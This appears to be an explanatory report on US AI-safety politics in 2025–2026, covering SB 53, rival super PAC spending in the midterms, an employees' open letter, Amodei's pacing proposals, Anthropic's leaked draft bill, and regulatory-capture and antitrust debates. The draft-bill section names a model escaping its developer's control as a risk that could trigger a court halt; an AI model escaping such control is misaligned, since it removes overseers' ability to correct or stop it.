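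SB 53 makes a company's framework enforceable, but the company decides what to put in it. The company can weaken the framework if it publishes the change and the reasons for it within 30 days, so competitor clauses remain legal. Thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a separate framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, so breaking the policy would not necessarily break the law. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic took in about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

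Anthropic already published most of what SB 53 requires, so the law demanded little new from it and put its rivals under the same duty. In June 2025, when Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft supported the ban. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed it. He argued that companies might lose their incentive to disclose risks as models became more powerful, according to Channel NewsAsia's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. The Senate rejected the ban by 99 votes to 1.

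### The 2026 midterms

In August 2025, opponents of strict AI laws launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections. Two former members of Congress founded Public First to oppose it. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports how much the two sides raised, and NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports their spending and results.

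| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main donors | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic; Dario Amodei and other safety advocates |
| Raised | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

Anthropic gave Public First's policy arm $40 million in two equal installments. The company said the group could not use the second installment to influence any candidate's election, according to NDTV's *AI Firm Anthropic Donates $20 Million To Support AI Regulation Lobbying*. This condition has limited effect because the group can spend Anthropic's money on issue campaigns and other donors' money on candidates. Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million* reports that Amodei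 personally gave $1 million to an affiliated super PAC, and employees gave another $2.15 million in one quarter.

Leading the Future's higher success rate is poor evidence of influence, because many of the candidates it backed were running in safe seats. Its best-known victory was the defeat of Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had written New York's AI safety law. But Public First spent more on that race, $15 million to Leading the Future's $8 million, and still lost.

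The Bores race also cost Leading the Future money. Brockman and his wife had given the group $25 million, and they canceled a second $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected. Brockman said the group had become a "distraction" at the company, according to Marketplace's *AI spending takes center stage ahead of midterms* (2026). OpenAI's staff, who had used their leverage in 2023 to bring Altman back, were now using it against a campaign to limit regulation. Meta, which had put $65 million into its own political groups, took back $25 million, according to The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (2026).

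By the fall both networks had mostly stopped spending on contested races. An Intercept analysis found that they had put $50.7 million into the primaries but only 5% of their direct spending into competitive general elections, as summarized in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). Two-thirds of voters told NBC's exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good. Democrats won the House, where Wiener won a seat. Donors who wanted to prevent regulation could still succeed, though, since most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and the president can veto them.

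### The employees' letter and Amodei's September call

In July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the pace of automated AI research. Thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that the signatories wanted the ability to slow down later and did not ask for a slowdown now.

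The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI laboratory. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter, while Meta declined to comment (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). The companies gave up nothing, but the signatures made it harder for their leaders to say later that only outsiders were worried.

Amodei went further on September 12, proposing three steps:

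1. Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access.
2. Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments would seek an agreement with the rest of the world, including China.

He thought even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Altman agreed within hours, and Hassabis and Musk supported the general direction. On September 29, leading developers signed an accord at the White House promising to police themselves. President Trump called it "morally binding", but it was voluntary, like the White House commitments of 2023.

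### The bill Anthropic circulated

On October 16 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Developers could choose and pay their own evaluators, and the bill would override some state laws, according to Channel NewsAsia's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* and The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

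Safety advocates compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte had introduced that summer. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft reasonable but weaker, mainly because it gave the government much less power to write rules and shut models down in an emergency. Thezvi concluded in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* that Anthropic was more afraid of the government enforcing rules against it than of the government being unable to enforce them against everyone.

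Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied that the company had taken the threshold from California law. He also pointed out that the bill would let a court stop a company from using a dangerous model internally, which many earlier proposals would not have done (thezvi, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). But California uses the threshold to define the risks a company must assess and disclose, while Anthropic's bill used it to decide when the government could act and also required the danger to be imminent. The Hugging Face break-in would not have met that test.

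Bullock also offered a defense unrelated to profit, arguing that a president who disliked a company could abuse emergency powers. The Trump administration had already tried to cut Anthropic off from government work in February. This motive is hard to separate from profit, because a limit on political abuse also protects revenue. Cimino said Anthropic would revise the section on state laws.

### The 60 to 90 day wait

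On November 30 Amodei published a stronger plan for legislation:

- Companies would have to assess risks before they train advanced models or use them internally.
- Independent experts would test the models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
- Evaluators would work inside the companies.
- Companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help develop the next one, and an agency could extend the wait.
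- Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before making their models more capable.

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes these measures. Amodei also wrote that states should be free to set stricter rules in most areas, and that following the law should not protect a company from lawsuits. The October draft would have overridden some state laws, so his position on them is stricter.

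The wait would apply to research, so a company could still sell a new model during it. In the short run, this would cost the company much less than delaying the release. But a company that trained four such models a year could not use its newest model for capabilities research for 240 to 360 days of that year. Gould and Bostock nevertheless estimated that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by only 126 days, partly because researchers could keep using the previous model.

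The plan would affect each developer differently. Judging by their positions in late 2026:

| Developer | Possible gain | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Rivals would have to adopt practices it has partly adopted already | Much of its research speed, since Claude leads a growing share of its research |
| OpenAI | More time to fix unreliable agents without losing customers to Anthropic | Growth it needs before its stock market listing |
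| Google | It can wait more easily than rivals that depend on investors | Some of the speed with which it has been releasing models |
| Meta | Time to catch up, if the wait covers only models that advance the frontier | Freedom to publish its strongest models' weights |
| xAI | Time to catch up, on the same condition | The cost of building safety procedures that reviewers could not find |

Anthropic would lose something valuable under its own plan, which counts against the idea that the plan is only a way to hurt competitors. But it would lose much less than if it waited alone, and Amodei has not offered to adopt a 60-day wait unless other developers do. Anthropic's experimental wait is 14 days.

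### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, has accused Anthropic since October 2025 of regulatory capture, meaning that it shapes the rules that govern it to serve its own interests. He wrote in response to the November plan that large laboratories could absorb its fixed costs, but that the plan would not work for the many small, customized models that businesses use (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

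The answer depends on whom a law would cover. In June Anthropic proposed rules for developers that used more than 10^25 operations to train a model and either earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The startup in the earlier example would be exempt. A larger challenger would face the costs just as it began to threaten the leaders, and a developer of open models might struggle to satisfy a regulator who could not recall those models after release.

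The October draft is better evidence that Anthropic wanted to avoid strict control than that it wanted to shut out competitors. A company trying to shut out competitors would want demanding requirements, but the safety advocates mainly complained that the draft would hardly ever let the government use its power to block a model.

Sacks also argued in September that if Anthropic and OpenAI were frightened, they could simply slow down. He wrote that they had a "duopoly" at the frontier and that lawsuits and customers already gave them reason to be careful, according to Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). By November Google had released four Gemini 4 models in quick succession, so a slowdown by those two companies would not have been enough. Anthropic has also admitted that it might be unable to pay for a catastrophe, which limits how much lawsuits can deter it. Sacks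 was right, though, that each company could lawfully have slowed down on its own.

### Antitrust law and China

An agreement among developers to slow down is legally riskier than one company's decision to do so. US antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to release fewer models, a court might treat them as an ordinary cartel, whatever their reasons. Agreements on testing methods or sharing information about dangers are easier to defend.

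Amodei wrote that it would help if the government mediated such talks or at least enabled them. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) treats this as evidence that he wanted permission for a cartel. Lawyers would also advise a company with good motives to seek the government's involvement. Congress could avoid the problem by imposing the delay itself, and companies may lawfully lobby together for such a law.

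An American law would not bind Chinese developers, and Sacks thinks China is very unlikely to join a global agreement. Amodei himself says American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A 126-day delay would use up about four months of that lead. The loss could be smaller, because Chinese developers learn from American models and would have less to copy. Amodei also wants tighter controls on chip exports to preserve the lead. Competition from China is therefore a much stronger argument against an indefinite American halt than against this plan.

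### Critics who want a halt

The same estimate may explain why some people think the plan is too weak. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, said that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Westover and Sheffield argued that nobody can reliably judge how dangerous a future model will be, so officials could end up giving dangerous development "a stamp of approval". In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until Congress passed comprehensive rules.

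On November 12 Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal, they rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings about the danger to humanity. Eight states have separately asked a court to stop OpenAI from testing advanced models until it has adequate safeguards. An order against all five developers would partly solve the problem of going first, because they would have to stop together, but it would not cover foreign companies. By using leaders' warnings as evidence, the nonprofits' suit also gives executives a financial reason to say less about the risks in public.

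Amodei opposes a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. Thezvi wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included every country, since only the first of those reasons depends on China.

### The talks in December 2026

The companies now agree more on the need for limits than on what the limits should be. On the day Amodei published his plan, Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each threshold. Hassabis endorsed a British call for a global agreement based on human control, and Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman said there was "no path forward without regulation". VandeHei and Allen point out that eleven weeks of such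 statements had produced no new laws or real enforcement.

Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). Amodei says passing his plan will be one of his top priorities. Bullock doubts this, because the only federal bill Anthropic had promoted by then was the October draft. He has suggested that someone test it by writing the strong bill Amodei describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.
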